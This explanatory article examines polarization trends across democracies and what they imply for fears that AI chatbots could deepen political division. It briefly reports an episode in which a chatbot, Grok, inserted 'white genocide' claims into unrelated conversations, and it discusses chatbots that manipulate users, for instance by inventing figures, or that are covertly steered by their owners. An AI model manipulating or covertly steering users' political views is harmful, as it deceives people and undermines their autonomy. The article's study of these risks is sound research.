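# Polarization across democracies and what it implies for fears of AI persuasion

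## What is polarization, and why might AI persuasion worsen it?

Political polarization is the division of a society into opposed political camps, or the process by which it becomes divided. Researchers use the term for how much citizens dislike the other side, how far they disagree about policy, and how far apart their politicians stand. These do not always change together.

Worry about polarization grew alongside the internet. Facebook launched in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, and many people blamed social media for the bitterness of politics, above all in the United States. A newer worry is conversational AI, meaning chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own). These chatbots can change the political views of the people who use them. They might deepen the divisions a country already has, create new ones,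 or do neither. The history of the internet offers some guidance, because democracies adopted it at roughly the same time and their politics then changed in different ways.

### Three kinds of polarization

Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward other parties. An everyday example is a father who agrees with his daughter's fiancé about taxes and schools but still minds that the fiancé votes for the other side. *The origins and consequences of affective polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes Democrats and Republicans who call each other hypocritical, selfish and closed-minded, and do not want to socialize together.

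Researchers usually measure this with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They subtract a person's rating of the out-party (any party other than their own) from their rating of the in-party (the one they identify with or like best). In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) calculated that this gap averaged 27.4 points among American partisans in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. Where there are more than two parties, they give larger out-parties more weight. For example, if a voter gives 80 to her own party, 40 to a rival with 30 percent of partisans, and 20 to a small party with 10 percent, her weighted average for the out-parties is 35, so her gap is 45.

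Ideological polarization is how far apart citizens' positions on policy are, and how tightly those positions cluster into opposed camps. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, notes that a society can polarize without anyone becoming more extreme, if people within each camp come to agree with one another more. For example, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, found that in 1988 Americans who leaned right on most questions were not necessarily stricter about abortion than those who leaned left. By 2024, strict views on abortion usually went with right-leaning views on other questions.

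Some of the apparent growth in disagreement is partisan sorting, in which party becomes more closely matched with ideology, religion, race, education or place. If conservative Democrats become Republicans and liberal Republicans become Democrats, the parties' supporters move further apart on average, even though nobody has changed their views on anything except which party to support.

Elite polarization is how far apart parties and politicians are in their positions and conduct. Voters see it on the evening news when party leaders who used to negotiate budgets together refuse to appear together. Mehlhaff's American example is Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House of Representatives from 1995 to 1999, who called Democrats greedy, traitorous and dishonest in speeches.

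One kind of polarization can rise in a country while another does not. Mehlhaff finds high affective polarization but low ideological polarization in Spain after the new parties Vox and Podemos appeared. Spaniards strongly disliked each other's parties but disagreed much less about policy. In the United States, affective polarization began a long rise while Gingrich was Speaker of the House, but ideological polarization dipped in the early 2000s, when most Americans supported the wars that followed the September 11 attacks. Young and colleagues sorted Americans into two clusters by their answers to 14 policy questions and found that the distance between the clusters stayed roughly flat from 1988 to 2008 and rose only after that.

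The two measures disagree about the late 1990s. Mehlhaff's, which is based on where people place themselves between left and right, shows Americans already moving apart then, while Young and colleagues find little change. But neither shows ideological polarization rising in the early 2000s, when dislike between the parties was growing. This matters for AI because a chatbot that changes someone's mind about a tax may affect ideological polarization but may not change how that person feels about people who vote the other way.

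### What counts as AI persuasion

AI persuasion is a change in a person's views caused by messages that an AI system writes. The system might be directed by a campaign, a government, the company that owns the model, or nobody in particular.

Persuasion differs from manipulation, though writers draw the line in different places. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. A chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage with accurate figures is persuading, and one that invents the figures is manipulating. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and they count exploiting mental shortcuts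 as manipulation even when every statement is true. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. An experiment that records only whether people changed their views cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation unless someone also checks what the chatbot told them.

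AI persuasion also differs from the ranking of posts in a social media feed. A ranking algorithm selects and orders posts written mostly by other people, while a chatbot writes its own messages and responds to the user's objections. Both can influence politics, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The best evidence on both comes from randomized experiments. Researchers assign a treatment by chance, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than luck would produce must come from the treatment. An effect in percentage points is the difference between the percentages of each group that give a certain answer. For example, if 45 percent of the treated group and 40 percent of the comparison group support a policy, the effect is 5 points. An effect in standard deviations (SD) is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by a measure of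 how spread out the answers are. Researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some American voters discuss universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, with a chatbot that argued against their existing position, while others chatted about autumn. The single argument shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations (SD), or 21 percentage points when the researchers treated answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month. Standard deviations can also be used to measure change over time. The American thermometer gap grew by 28.9 points between 1978 and 2020. Boxell and colleagues put that rise at 1.08 SD, because individual gaps in 1978 had an SD of 26.7 points.

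### The fear

A chatbot can hold a separate argument with every voter at once, at any hour, and fit each reply to what that voter has just written. Human persuaders are expensive and get tired, and leaflets can't be adjusted mid-argument. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long exchanges allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and that nobody reviews the enormous number of conversations in which this could happen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI did better than expert human persuaders, and in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), current models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. AI persuasion is also becoming cheaper, though less dramatically than people sometimes suppose. Simon reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded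 voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

Several kinds of actor might use such a tool. Parties could give their supporters a fresh argument for every doubt, and the party with the best AI might win even if a rival had the stronger case. A foreign state that wanted to paralyze a country rather than win it over could argue opposite sides to different people. The owners of AI models have the most direct access, since they control the instructions that their chatbots follow. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the insertions were clumsy. Velez and colleagues took the episode as a sign that a chatbot could also favor some sources and arguments over others without its users ever finding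 out.

Persuasion does not necessarily divide people, since a persuader who won everyone over would leave a country more united. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a ruling elite benefits from a divided public. The elite needs majority support to enact either of two policies, and it does not know which one it will want next. It can change the share of the public that supports each policy, at a cost that rises faster than the size of the change. If 80 percent of the public backs one policy and the elite comes to want the other, it has to move 30 percent of the population to reach the halfway line. If the split is 51 to 49, it has to move only 1 percent. A nearly even split therefore makes it easier for the elite to switch policies later. In the model, an elite that intervenes at all never moves opinion further from an even split, and cheaper persuasion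 speeds up the movement toward one.

The result weakens when two rival elites take turns in power. A public near the halfway line is just as easy for the rival to win back, so each side has a reason to build a majority large enough to be hard to overturn. Cheaper persuasion can then raise or lower polarization, depending on where opinion starts and how much persuasion costs. Kunievsky also defines polarization narrowly, as an even split on one yes-or-no question, so a 51 to 49 referendum would score close to the maximum even if the two sides were on friendly terms. The model gives elites a motive to divide the public, but it doesn't establish whether AI can do so or whether the two sides would come to dislike each other.

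### The comparative reply

People made similar predictions about social media, and the best-known objection to those predictions compares countries. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, an essay that the magazine *Asterisk* published in 2025, argued that countries with similar rates of social media use had polarized very differently, so social media was unlikely to be the main cause. He leaned on the work of Boxell and colleagues, who found that affective polarization rose fastest in the United States and fell in six of the twelve countries they studied. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

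1. Democracies had similar technology exposure: similar shares of their populations took up social media, and similar amounts of political content reached people through it.
2. While the technology spread, polarization rose steeply in some of these countries, rose a little in others and fell in a few.
3. If the technology were the main cause of polarization, countries with similar exposure would have polarized to a similar degree.
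4. So the technology is unlikely to be the main cause.

Williams also argues that American polarization began to grow decades before social media existed, and that between 1996 and 2016 it grew most among older Americans, who used social media least. He is fairly confident that social media is not the main cause of America's troubles with truth and rational debate, including polarization, and much more confident that it is not the only cause. He accepts that the platforms may speed up harmful trends.

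Steps 2 and 3 need testing. Step 2 is true only if the countries diverged while the technology was spreading, but a trend line that begins in the 1970s mixes those years with decades when hardly anyone was online.

Step 3 is a claim about causes, and it is easier to miss. In an earlier version of their paper, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) expressed its assumptions as a model in which a country's expected polarization equals a fixed starting level plus β times its use of the technology. Each extra unit of use adds β to polarization, and β is the same in every country. If β is positive, polarization should rise wherever use rises, and rise fastest where use grows fastest. They thought the real world was unlikely to meet these assumptions, but that anyone who still blames a technology after the model's predictions fail should name a specific, plausible way the model is wrong.

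Williams was writing about social media, so using his argument against the fear of AI also requires an analogy between a feed of other people's posts and a chatbot that responds to the user's arguments. Anyone who finds that analogy weak can accept all four steps of his argument and still worry about chatbots.

### Amplification and creation

Amplification is the hypothesis that a technology widens the divisions a country already has, and does so most where they are deepest. NYU Stern's *Fueling The Fire* (2021) took a similar view of social media in the United States, arguing that the platforms are not the main cause of partisan hatred but that using them intensifies it. Williams grants that platforms may accelerate existing trends, which is close to this view, but his main claim is that America's divisions are "largely reflected on social media, not created by it", and reflecting divisions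 does not widen them.

Creation is the hypothesis that a technology divides the public along new lines. For example, chatbots would create a division if they led neighbors to stop speaking to each other over universal basic income. Velez and colleagues chose that issue for their experiment partly because few Americans have settled views about it and its appeal crosses party lines.

AI persuasion need not worsen polarization. A chatbot that moved every party's supporters the same distance in the same direction would not change the gap between them, and one that argued against each person's position might narrow it.

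Amplification is the kind of specific failure that Boxell and colleagues asked for, because it makes β larger in countries that are already divided. A technology that worked this way would produce steep rises in polarization in some countries and almost none in others with the same exposure, a pattern Williams takes as evidence against a technological cause. Creation is harder to see in the existing data. Feeling thermometers measure attitudes toward parties, so a split along a new line would hardly register until some party took it up.

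## Did democracies with the same technology polarize differently?

Democracies with the same technology did polarize differently over the past four decades. For the years in which people took up social media, the differences are much less certain, and the popular claim that polarization fell in half of the countries does not hold up. Both findings come from work by Boxell and colleagues, who combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies. Other researchers have since covered more countries and measured polarization in other ways, and they often disagree about which countries have polarized most.

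### Measuring the gap

Boxell and colleagues began with the 1973 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Ten of them, including the United States, had an election study from before 1985 that asked people how they felt about the parties. The researchers added Australia and New Zealand because they thought these would make interesting comparisons.

Some surveys asked how people felt toward a party, and others asked how much they liked it or sympathized with it. The answer scales differed too, so the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). They also left out "leaners", people who name a party only when asked a second time, because some surveys asked only once.

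For each remaining person, they calculated the weighted thermometer gap, in which larger out-parties count for more:

partisan affect = sum over other parties of (that party's partisans ÷ partisans of all other parties) × (own-party rating − that party's rating)

Suppose three parties have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a country's partisans, and a supporter of the largest rates them 80, 40 and 20. She rates the other two parties 40 and 60 points below her own, and their weights are 30/50 and 20/50, so her partisan affect is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. A country's affective polarization is the average of this figure across all its partisans.

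The weights stop a tiny party that everyone detests from dominating the result. But they also allow the polarization score to change when nobody's feelings do. If the third party grew to 40 percent of partisans and the second shrank to 10, the same woman with the same ratings would score 56. Leininger, Grünewald and Buntfuß (2024), in *Ideological and Affective Polarization in Multiparty Systems*, similarly note that weighted measures in general change when voters switch parties, even if the parties stay the same. This is a problem for comparisons over time in any country where a widely disliked party has grown large.

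### Trends over four decades

The American gap roughly doubled between 1978 and 2020. To compare countries, Boxell and colleagues fitted a straight line through each country's surveys. The table gives each line's slope, converted to points per decade, and its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of slopes that fit the surveys reasonably well.

| Country | First survey | Number of surveys | Trend (points per decade) | 95% interval |
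|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1978 | 17 | +5.6 | +3.7 to +7.5 |
| Switzerland | 1975 | 6 | +5.1 | −2.4 to +12.6 |
| France | 1967 | 6 | +2.6 | −0.1 to +5.3 |
| Denmark | 1971 | 12 | +2.1 | +1.2 to +3.1 |
| Canada | 1968 | 11 | +1.5 | −0.7 to +3.8 |
| New Zealand | 1990 | 10 | +1.4 | −1.8 to +4.6 |
| Japan | 1967 | 6 | −0.3 | −7.3 to +6.7 |
| Australia | 1993 | 10 | −0.5 | −2.8 to +1.7 |
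| Britain | 1979 | 9 | −1.1 | −7.8 to +5.6 |
| Norway | 1981 | 10 | −1.5 | −3.4 to +0.5 |
| Sweden | 1979 | 10 | −3.0 | −5.8 to −0.2 |
| Germany (West) | 1977 | 42 | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.1 |

Of these trends, only the rises in the United States and Denmark and the falls in Sweden and Germany are statistically distinguishable from zero. The American trend is distinguishable from every other country's except Switzerland's, which is estimated from six surveys.

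Polarization rose in the United States because Americans came to dislike other parties more. Their ratings of other parties fell by 6.2 points per decade, faster than in any other country in the sample. The gap between their ratings of their own party and of other parties grew by 5.6 points per decade, so their ratings of their own party can hardly have changed.

The United States also stands out for rising disagreement over policy. Boxell and colleagues cite a comparison of seventeen countries from 1989 to 2010, in which Mirko Draca and Carlo Schwarz found that ideological polarization increased most in the United States. Petrova (2026) reports in *American issue polarization surged after 2008 as the left moved further left* that Young and colleagues' clustering method detected growing division over issues in the United States but no such trend worldwide.

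Boxell and colleagues say that the straight line describes only the average change over the forty years. In all twelve countries the readings differ from the line by more than sampling error can explain, and in Britain the gap seems to widen and narrow in cycles.

### Before and after 2000

In Sweden, the gap narrowed by 5.3 points per decade before 2000 and widened by 3.4 points per decade afterward. Sweden still counts as a country where polarization fell, because a single line through all ten surveys over four decades slopes downward. But the fall was probably over by the time Facebook launched in 2004.

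Boxell and colleagues obtained the two Swedish figures by fitting a line that can bend in 2000. They did the same for every country:

| Country | Before 2000 (points per decade) | After 2000 (points per decade) | 95% interval after 2000 | Surveys after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.8 | +9.3 | +5.2 to +13.3 | 5 |
| Switzerland | +6.8 | +0.4 | −23.9 to +24.7 | 3 |
| France | +1.5 | +5.1 | −0.2 to +10.4 | 4 |
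| Denmark | +1.7 | +3.4 | −2.9 to +9.6 | 5 |
| Canada | −0.1 | +4.7 | −0.5 to +10.0 | 5 |
| New Zealand | −2.7 | +3.4 | −4.5 to +11.4 | 6 |
| Japan | −2.3 | +6.6 | −10.4 to +23.5 | 3 |
| Australia | −4.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 to +4.6 | 7 |
| Britain | −2.0 | −0.1 | −11.6 to +11.5 | 5 |
| Norway | −3.0 | +0.4 | −3.4 to +4.1 | 5 |
| Sweden | −5.3 | +3.4 | −4.2 to +11.1 | 3 |
| Germany (West) | −4.6 | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 | 18 |

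After 2000, polarization trended upward in every country except Germany, where it fell, and Britain, where it was roughly flat. This undermines the best-known evidence for Dan Williams's argument that social media is unlikely to be the main cause of polarization. Over the whole period, polarization fell in six of the twelve countries. But after 2000, it clearly rose in two of those six, Japan and Sweden, stayed roughly flat in Australia, Britain and Norway, and kept falling only in Germany.

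Only the American rise and the German fall are distinguishable from zero, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that polarization rose nearly everywhere. The three surveys in Japan are compatible with anything from a steep fall to a rise more than twice as fast as the American one.

Williams's argument depends on countries having diverged while social media was spreading, and some of them did. At the rates in the table, the American gap would widen by about 19 points in twenty years, and the Australian and Norwegian gaps by about 1 point. The American rate differs from the Australian, Norwegian and German rates by too much to be explained by chance. For the other eight countries, the surveys can't rule out a rise as fast as the American one.

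In eleven of the twelve countries, the trend in polarization was higher after 2000 than before. This includes Germany, where polarization kept falling but about half as fast. The exception is Switzerland, which has three surveys on each side of 2000. If the direction of each country's change in trend were a coin toss, at least eleven of the twelve would go the same way less than 1 percent of the time.

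If a technology raised the trend in polarization by the same amount in every country, we would expect to see an upward bend nearly everywhere. The differences between countries would not change, so comparing equally exposed countries could not reveal the effect. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization did not rise faster where online news grew faster, but that comparison between countries could also miss an effect that was the same everywhere.

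Still, the bends are weak evidence against technology as a cause of polarization. Individually, only the American and Swedish bends are statistically distinguishable from no bend. The countries are also not independent data points, because they went through many of the same events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. And the researchers chose to put the bend in 2000, four years before Facebook existed.

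A different collection of surveys also counts against a large common effect. *How warm are political interactions?* uses the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems (CSES), which puts the same questions to voters in many countries after elections. It finds that the gap between ratings of in-parties and out-parties rose only slightly within countries between 1996 and 2019, by too little to distinguish from zero. The chance that two randomly chosen people support different parties rose from 70.8 to 75.1 percent, because votes had spread across more parties.

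### How the measure changes the ranking

Boxell and colleagues reran their analysis over the whole period with different choices about whom and what to count. Polarization rose in the United States in every version, by 4.7 to 5.6 points per decade. Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany had falling trends in every version that could include them. The ranking of the other countries varied more.

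In one version of the analysis, they counted only each country's two largest parties and used only surveys in which the same two parties were largest. Canada's rise of 1.5 points per decade became a fall of 3.3. Japan's slight fall became a rise of 23 points per decade, four times the American rate, though that estimate rests on three surveys. In another version, they rounded every answer to a five-point scale so that countries would not look different just because their surveys offered finer choices. Switzerland's rate of increase then overtook that of the United States, at 5.7 points per decade against 5.3.

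They also tried defining a person's own party as the one they rate highest, whether or not they identify with it. With this definition, the United States and Switzerland tied at 4.7 points, and Germany's fall shrank from 3.7 points per decade to 1.7.

The wording of a survey question can affect the measured trend. Some American surveys included a second question about feelings toward the parties, with a different answer scale, and its trend differed from the main question's by 1.2 points per decade. The difference might be due to chance, but it is about as large as the entire trend in Britain or New Zealand.

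The direction of a country's trend can depend on the year its data begin. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* (Garzia, Ferreira da Silva and Maye, 2023) uses 191 election studies from eighteen democracies, going back as far as 1961. Its British series includes three early elections with very low polarization that Boxell and colleagues did not have. With those elections included, British polarization rises by 2.3 points per decade on a 100-point scale instead of falling by 1.1. Both figures are correct for the elections they cover, but the longer series rises because it starts in the 1960s, when British partisans were mild.

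Garzia and colleagues could measure the trend among partisans in seventeen countries, and found that polarization rose in eleven and fell in six. Seven of these trends passed a lenient statistical test: the rises in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the fall in Australia. The American rise was again the steepest, at 5 points per decade.

They then repeated the exercise for the whole electorate, including people who support no party, by comparing each person's favorite party with the rest. Most of the rises disappeared. Polarization clearly rose in the United States and Germany, clearly fell in Sweden, and showed no clear trend in the other countries.

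Garzia and colleagues suggest that the number of partisans has shrunk in many countries, leaving a more committed core. If half of 100 partisans have a gap of 60 points and the other half have a gap of 20, the average gap is 40. If the half with the smaller gap stop identifying with a party, the average among the remaining partisans rises to 60, although nobody's feelings have changed. A rise in the average gap among partisans can therefore reflect people leaving parties as well as people growing angrier.

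Germany is the hardest case to interpret. It is the only country where Boxell and colleagues found a clear fall in polarization after 2000, and one of only two where Garzia and colleagues found a clear rise across the electorate. The two studies cover different periods and populations. Boxell and colleagues used yearly opinion polls of West Germans, while Garzia and colleagues used election studies and added East Germans from 1990 onward. Claims that Germany became less polarized after adopting social media should therefore specify the population and the measure.

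### Less liking, more dislike

A gap can stay the same while the feelings behind it change. A voter who rates her own party 90 and the others 50 is fond of her party and neutral about the rest. If her ratings later fall to 70 and 30, the gap is still 40 points, but she now dislikes the others as much as she likes her own.

*In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* (Garzia and Ferreira da Silva, 2025) looked for this pattern in 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. It treated the middle of the rating scale as neutral. "In-party love" is how far a person rates their favorite party above the middle, and "out-party hate" is how far below the middle they rate the other parties on average, weighted by the parties' votes. In the example, the voter's love drops from 40 to 20, and her hate rises from 0 to 20.

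People's ratings of their favorite party fell in eleven of the twelve countries, and their ratings of other parties fell in nine. Dislike of other parties grew relative to liking for one's own in ten countries, and the change was statistically significant in Denmark, Germany, Greece, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. In recent elections in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, dislike of other parties was stronger than liking for one's own. The figures for Italy and Spain use ratings of party leaders because surveys there seldom asked about the parties themselves.

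The gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate others has mostly not grown, as Garzia and Ferreira da Silva acknowledge. But other democracies have changed in ways more similar to the United States than the gap alone suggests. Americans came to dislike other parties more while their opinion of their own stayed the same, so the gap widened. Germans and Britons came to think less of both, so much of the change does not show up in the gap. A technology that made people more contemptuous of politics in general could produce the German and British pattern without registering as affective polarization. However, these trends start in the 1960s, and Garzia and Ferreira da Silva do not test whether they sped up once people went online.

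Some people dislike a political camp without belonging to one. *‘Them’ without ‘us’*, a study of negative political identities in Brazil, defines affective polarization as hostility toward political out-groups, whether people draw the line by party, ideology, social group or a single issue. By that definition, a Brazilian who loathes one party and cares for no other counts as polarized. Boxell and colleagues would leave that person out because they measure the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about others.

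### Beyond the rich democracies

Few surveys outside the rich democracies ask people how warmly they feel toward each party. Leininger and colleagues note that the CSES is the only large, public survey that asks this across many countries, and it runs in each country only around elections. Researchers who want to include Brazil, India or South Korea have to estimate the missing ratings with a statistical model or ask experts instead.

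Mehlhaff took the first approach. He used about 3.5 million answers from 35 survey programs to build the Polarization in Comparative Attitudes Project, or PolarCAP, which has yearly estimates through 2019 of ideological polarization in 92 countries and affective polarization in 52. His model first estimates how answers were spread in each country and year, adjusting for differences between surveys and using data from nearby years where no survey exists. It then finds clusters in the answers. For the United States in 2016, it finds a cold cluster around 15 degrees and a warm one around 60, without using anyone's party identification.

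The final step measures how much of the variation in people's answers lies between the clusters:

polarization ≈ 1 − (variation within clusters ÷ total variation)

If 20 percent of the variation lies within the clusters, the score is about 0.8. The score rises when the clusters move apart or tighten.

Mehlhaff checked the estimates against what historians know about particular countries. In Mexico, both kinds of polarization peaked in the 1980s, during a debt crisis and after the government's poor response to the 1985 earthquake. Both were lowest around 2000, when voters from several camps united to remove the party that had ruled for decades. Affective polarization then climbed toward the 2006 presidential election, in which less than 0.6 percent of the vote separated the top two candidates. Around 2010, after a coup and mass protests, Thailand was among the most polarized countries, while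 Germany was among the least. In 1980, before the web existed, El Salvador and Nicaragua were both in turmoil and among the most ideologically polarized countries.

Mehlhaff does not consider these stories a rigorous test, since nearly any rise or fall can be matched to some event in a country's history. They do show that polarization has risen and fallen substantially without digital technology. Changes in survey questions can also shift the measurements. In South Africa, measured affective polarization rose sharply around 1990, partly because pollsters began asking about the African National Congress, which the apartheid government had banned until then.

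PolarCAP agrees poorly with other datasets. For the countries and years that both cover, its estimates of affective polarization correlate at only 0.19 with those of Boxell and colleagues, where 1 means that two sets of estimates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The older datasets agree better with each other, but not always well. Boxell and colleagues' figures correlate at 0.78 with Garzia and colleagues' index for partisans, but that index correlates at only 0.54 with another team's version of it.

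Mehlhaff argues that PolarCAP ought to differ from other measures, because it corrects for known biases in surveys and gives higher scores when groups are tightly clustered as well as far apart. That is reasonable, but it means that which country ranks as most polarized depends heavily on the measure used. Several earlier studies ranked the United States near the middle for affective polarization, even though it had risen fastest there. Mehlhaff's book describes American polarization in the 2010s as very high. The University of Chicago's summary of his work, *Explaining Political Polarization*, calls it "not extreme" by global historical standards. Both descriptions could be fair if the United States is more divided than most of its peers but less divided than countries in serious crisis have been.

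### Asking experts instead of voters

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts to rate their countries. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other specialists contribute. The ratings now run to 2025 and cover Brazil, India, Poland, South Korea and Turkey as well as rich Western countries.

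One question V-Dem asks its experts is "Is society polarized into antagonistic, political camps?" Our World in Data's *Political polarization score (central estimate)* (2026) lists the possible answers. A 0 means supporters of opposing camps generally interact in a friendly way, a 2 means friendly and hostile interactions are equally likely, and a 4 means interactions are generally hostile. The experts are supposed to consider family functions, workplaces, clubs and free time, as well as political arguments. V-Dem then uses a statistical model to convert their answers to a continuous scale.

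These ratings give a much gloomier picture than the surveys. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2022), an American think tank, found that polarization had risen since 2005 in every region except Oceania. It described polarization in India as having skyrocketed, and in Brazil, Mexico and the United States as extreme. East Asia had long had low levels, but tensions in South Korea and Taiwan were pushing them up. In Europe, the rise came mainly from the east and center of the continent, the Balkans and the south. Boxell and colleagues covered none of those parts of Europe, so their twelve countries leave out much of the polarization that the experts consider worst.

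Differences in coverage can't fully explain the disagreement. *Political polarisation compared* (van der Veen, 2023) used surveys and party manifestos to cover more than 100 countries over more than 25 years. It found that affective polarization had decreased among ordinary citizens but risen among elites, while ideological polarization had stayed stable in both groups.

That last finding suggests one reason why expert ratings and surveys differ. Experts watch politicians closely. If they judge a society partly by how its leaders treat one another, their polarization ratings will rise when leaders become more hostile, even if the public does not. Democratic decline could also raise their ratings, because an expert who has just watched a government attack the courts may overestimate how hostile ordinary people have become. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic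 in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. They class India as an autocracy, and Brazil and Poland as countries where democratic decline ended only recently. But the public in such countries may really have become more hostile. The political scientist Jennifer McCoy writes in SDG Action's *Stopping polarization from destroying democracy* that high levels of "us versus them" polarization go along with democratic erosion.

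Another difference is that a thermometer measures feelings toward a party, while V-Dem's question concerns how people treat each other. Someone can despise a party and still get along with a brother who votes for it. This difference probably explains less than it seems to, since Mehlhaff cites evidence that people's ratings of parties reflect their feelings about those parties' supporters. But Leininger and colleagues point to research in which thermometer ratings matched anger, fear and disgust only moderately well, so surveys may miss some of the hostility that experts notice.

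Survey timing could widen the disagreement between surveys and experts about how divided a country is. Leininger and colleagues report that affective polarization drops sharply after an election. Most party thermometer ratings come from election surveys, so they probably overstate the everyday level, whereas experts rate the whole year. But this should not affect the trend much if every survey comes at the same point in the electoral cycle.

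The expert ratings support Williams less than the twelve-country comparison does. They show polarization rising in nearly every region since 2005, which is closer to what a common effect would produce, although the size of the rise varied greatly. But the wider comparison is also weaker evidence, because it includes countries that went online at different times. Australia, Norway and the United States went online at about the same time, so differences in exposure are unlikely to explain why their politics diverged. India and much of Africa went online later, so a steep rise in India could come from the later arrival of cheap phones or from something in Indian politics. Ratings of polarization alone are not enough to tell which.

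## Does internet use explain the differences between countries?

Internet use doesn't explain the differences between countries in any simple way. In the twelve countries Boxell and colleagues studied, polarization did not grow faster where internet use grew faster, but a comparison of so few countries can easily miss a real relationship. Studies that compare people or places within one country avoid some of the problems of comparing countries, but their results are mixed.

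### How similar was exposure?

Williams's argument starts from the premise that democracies had similar technology exposure. For internet access, that is broadly true. Boxell and colleagues used World Bank figures on the share of people who had been online in the past three months. It grew by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points a year in all twelve countries. For news, they used a 2020 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford, which asked people whether they had got news online in the past week. Six of the countries compare as follows:

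| Country | Growth in internet use (points per year) | Got news online in the past week, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 72% |
| Britain | 4.1 | 77% |
| Denmark | 4.2 | 80% |
| Germany | 3.9 | 70% |
| Japan | 4.1 | 62% |
| Norway | 4.0 | 88% |

Americans were not unusually keen on online news. Norwegians were much keener, and polarization in Norway hardly changed after 2000.

Use of social media for news varied more. *Social Media Use and Political Engagement in Polarized Times*, a study of 27 democracies, cites 2022 figures showing that 42 percent of internet users in the United States got news from social media, compared with 32 percent in Germany and 28 percent in Japan. Polarization fell in Germany in the opinion polls that Boxell and colleagues used. If social media does polarize people, Germans' lower use of it for news could explain some of the difference between Germany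 and the United States.

Some of these differences remain. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 18 percent of Germans now call social media and video sites their main source of news, compared with an average of 30 percent across 48 countries and territories. In Japan, more people still get news from news organizations' own websites and apps than from social media. Germany and Denmark are two of only three places surveyed where people watch news on television at least as much as they watch it online.

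People can also use the same platform and see very different politics, which a count of its users would not show. The study of 27 democracies describes earlier research by Urman, who examined the Twitter audiences of political parties in 16 democracies. In Denmark, all the parties' accounts had overlapping audiences, while in the United States and South Korea there was no overlap.

It is hard to tell cause from effect in Urman's finding. Separate audiences might make Americans more hostile to the other party, or Americans who were already hostile might have chosen not to follow its politicians, in which case the difference in exposure would be a result of polarization.

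Access figures also don't measure how much time people spend online. Someone who checks a train timetable once a month and someone who argues about immigration online every night both count as internet users. So the premise that countries have similar exposure holds for internet access, but it is doubtful for the amount of political content people see on social media, which is the main worry.

### The correlation across countries

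Boxell and colleagues ranked countries by their trend in online news use and by their trend in affective polarization, then calculated a rank correlation, which measures how well the two orders match. A value of −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

The correlation was −0.26 for online news and −0.29 for internet use in general. Neither is statistically distinguishable from zero, and both are slightly negative, whereas we would expect a positive correlation if the internet drove polarization. For the years after 2000 alone, the correlation for internet use was −0.08.

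Boxell and colleagues' simple model assumes that internet use is the only cause of polarization and works equally strongly everywhere. In the United States, polarization rose by 5.6 points per decade and internet use by 33.7 percentage points, so under this model each percentage point of internet use adds about 0.17 points of polarization. Polarization should then have risen by 6.4 points per decade in Germany and 6.7 in Norway, but it fell by 3.7 and 1.5. The model fails, though hardly anyone believes that the internet is the only cause of polarization.

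The weaker claim, that the internet was one cause among several, is much harder to test with so few countries. With twelve, a rank correlation, positive or negative, has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Boxell and colleagues had no online news figures for New Zealand, which left eleven countries and raised the threshold to about 0.62. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, which social scientists would consider substantial, a study of twelve countries would miss it roughly two times in three.

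The correlation of −0.26 is therefore compatible with a true value from about −0.75 to +0.4. A strong positive relationship is unlikely, but a modest one is still plausible.

The data behind the correlation have weaknesses too:

- **The online news trend comes from a single survey.** Boxell and colleagues assumed that nobody got news online in 1995 and drew a straight line from there to each country's 2020 figure. The "trend" is therefore just the 2020 figure divided by 25 years. A country where people took up online news in 2000 looks the same as one where they did so in 2015.
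- **Some of the polarization trends are very uncertain.** Japan's true place in the ranking, for example, could be almost anywhere. Random errors like this usually pull a correlation toward zero.
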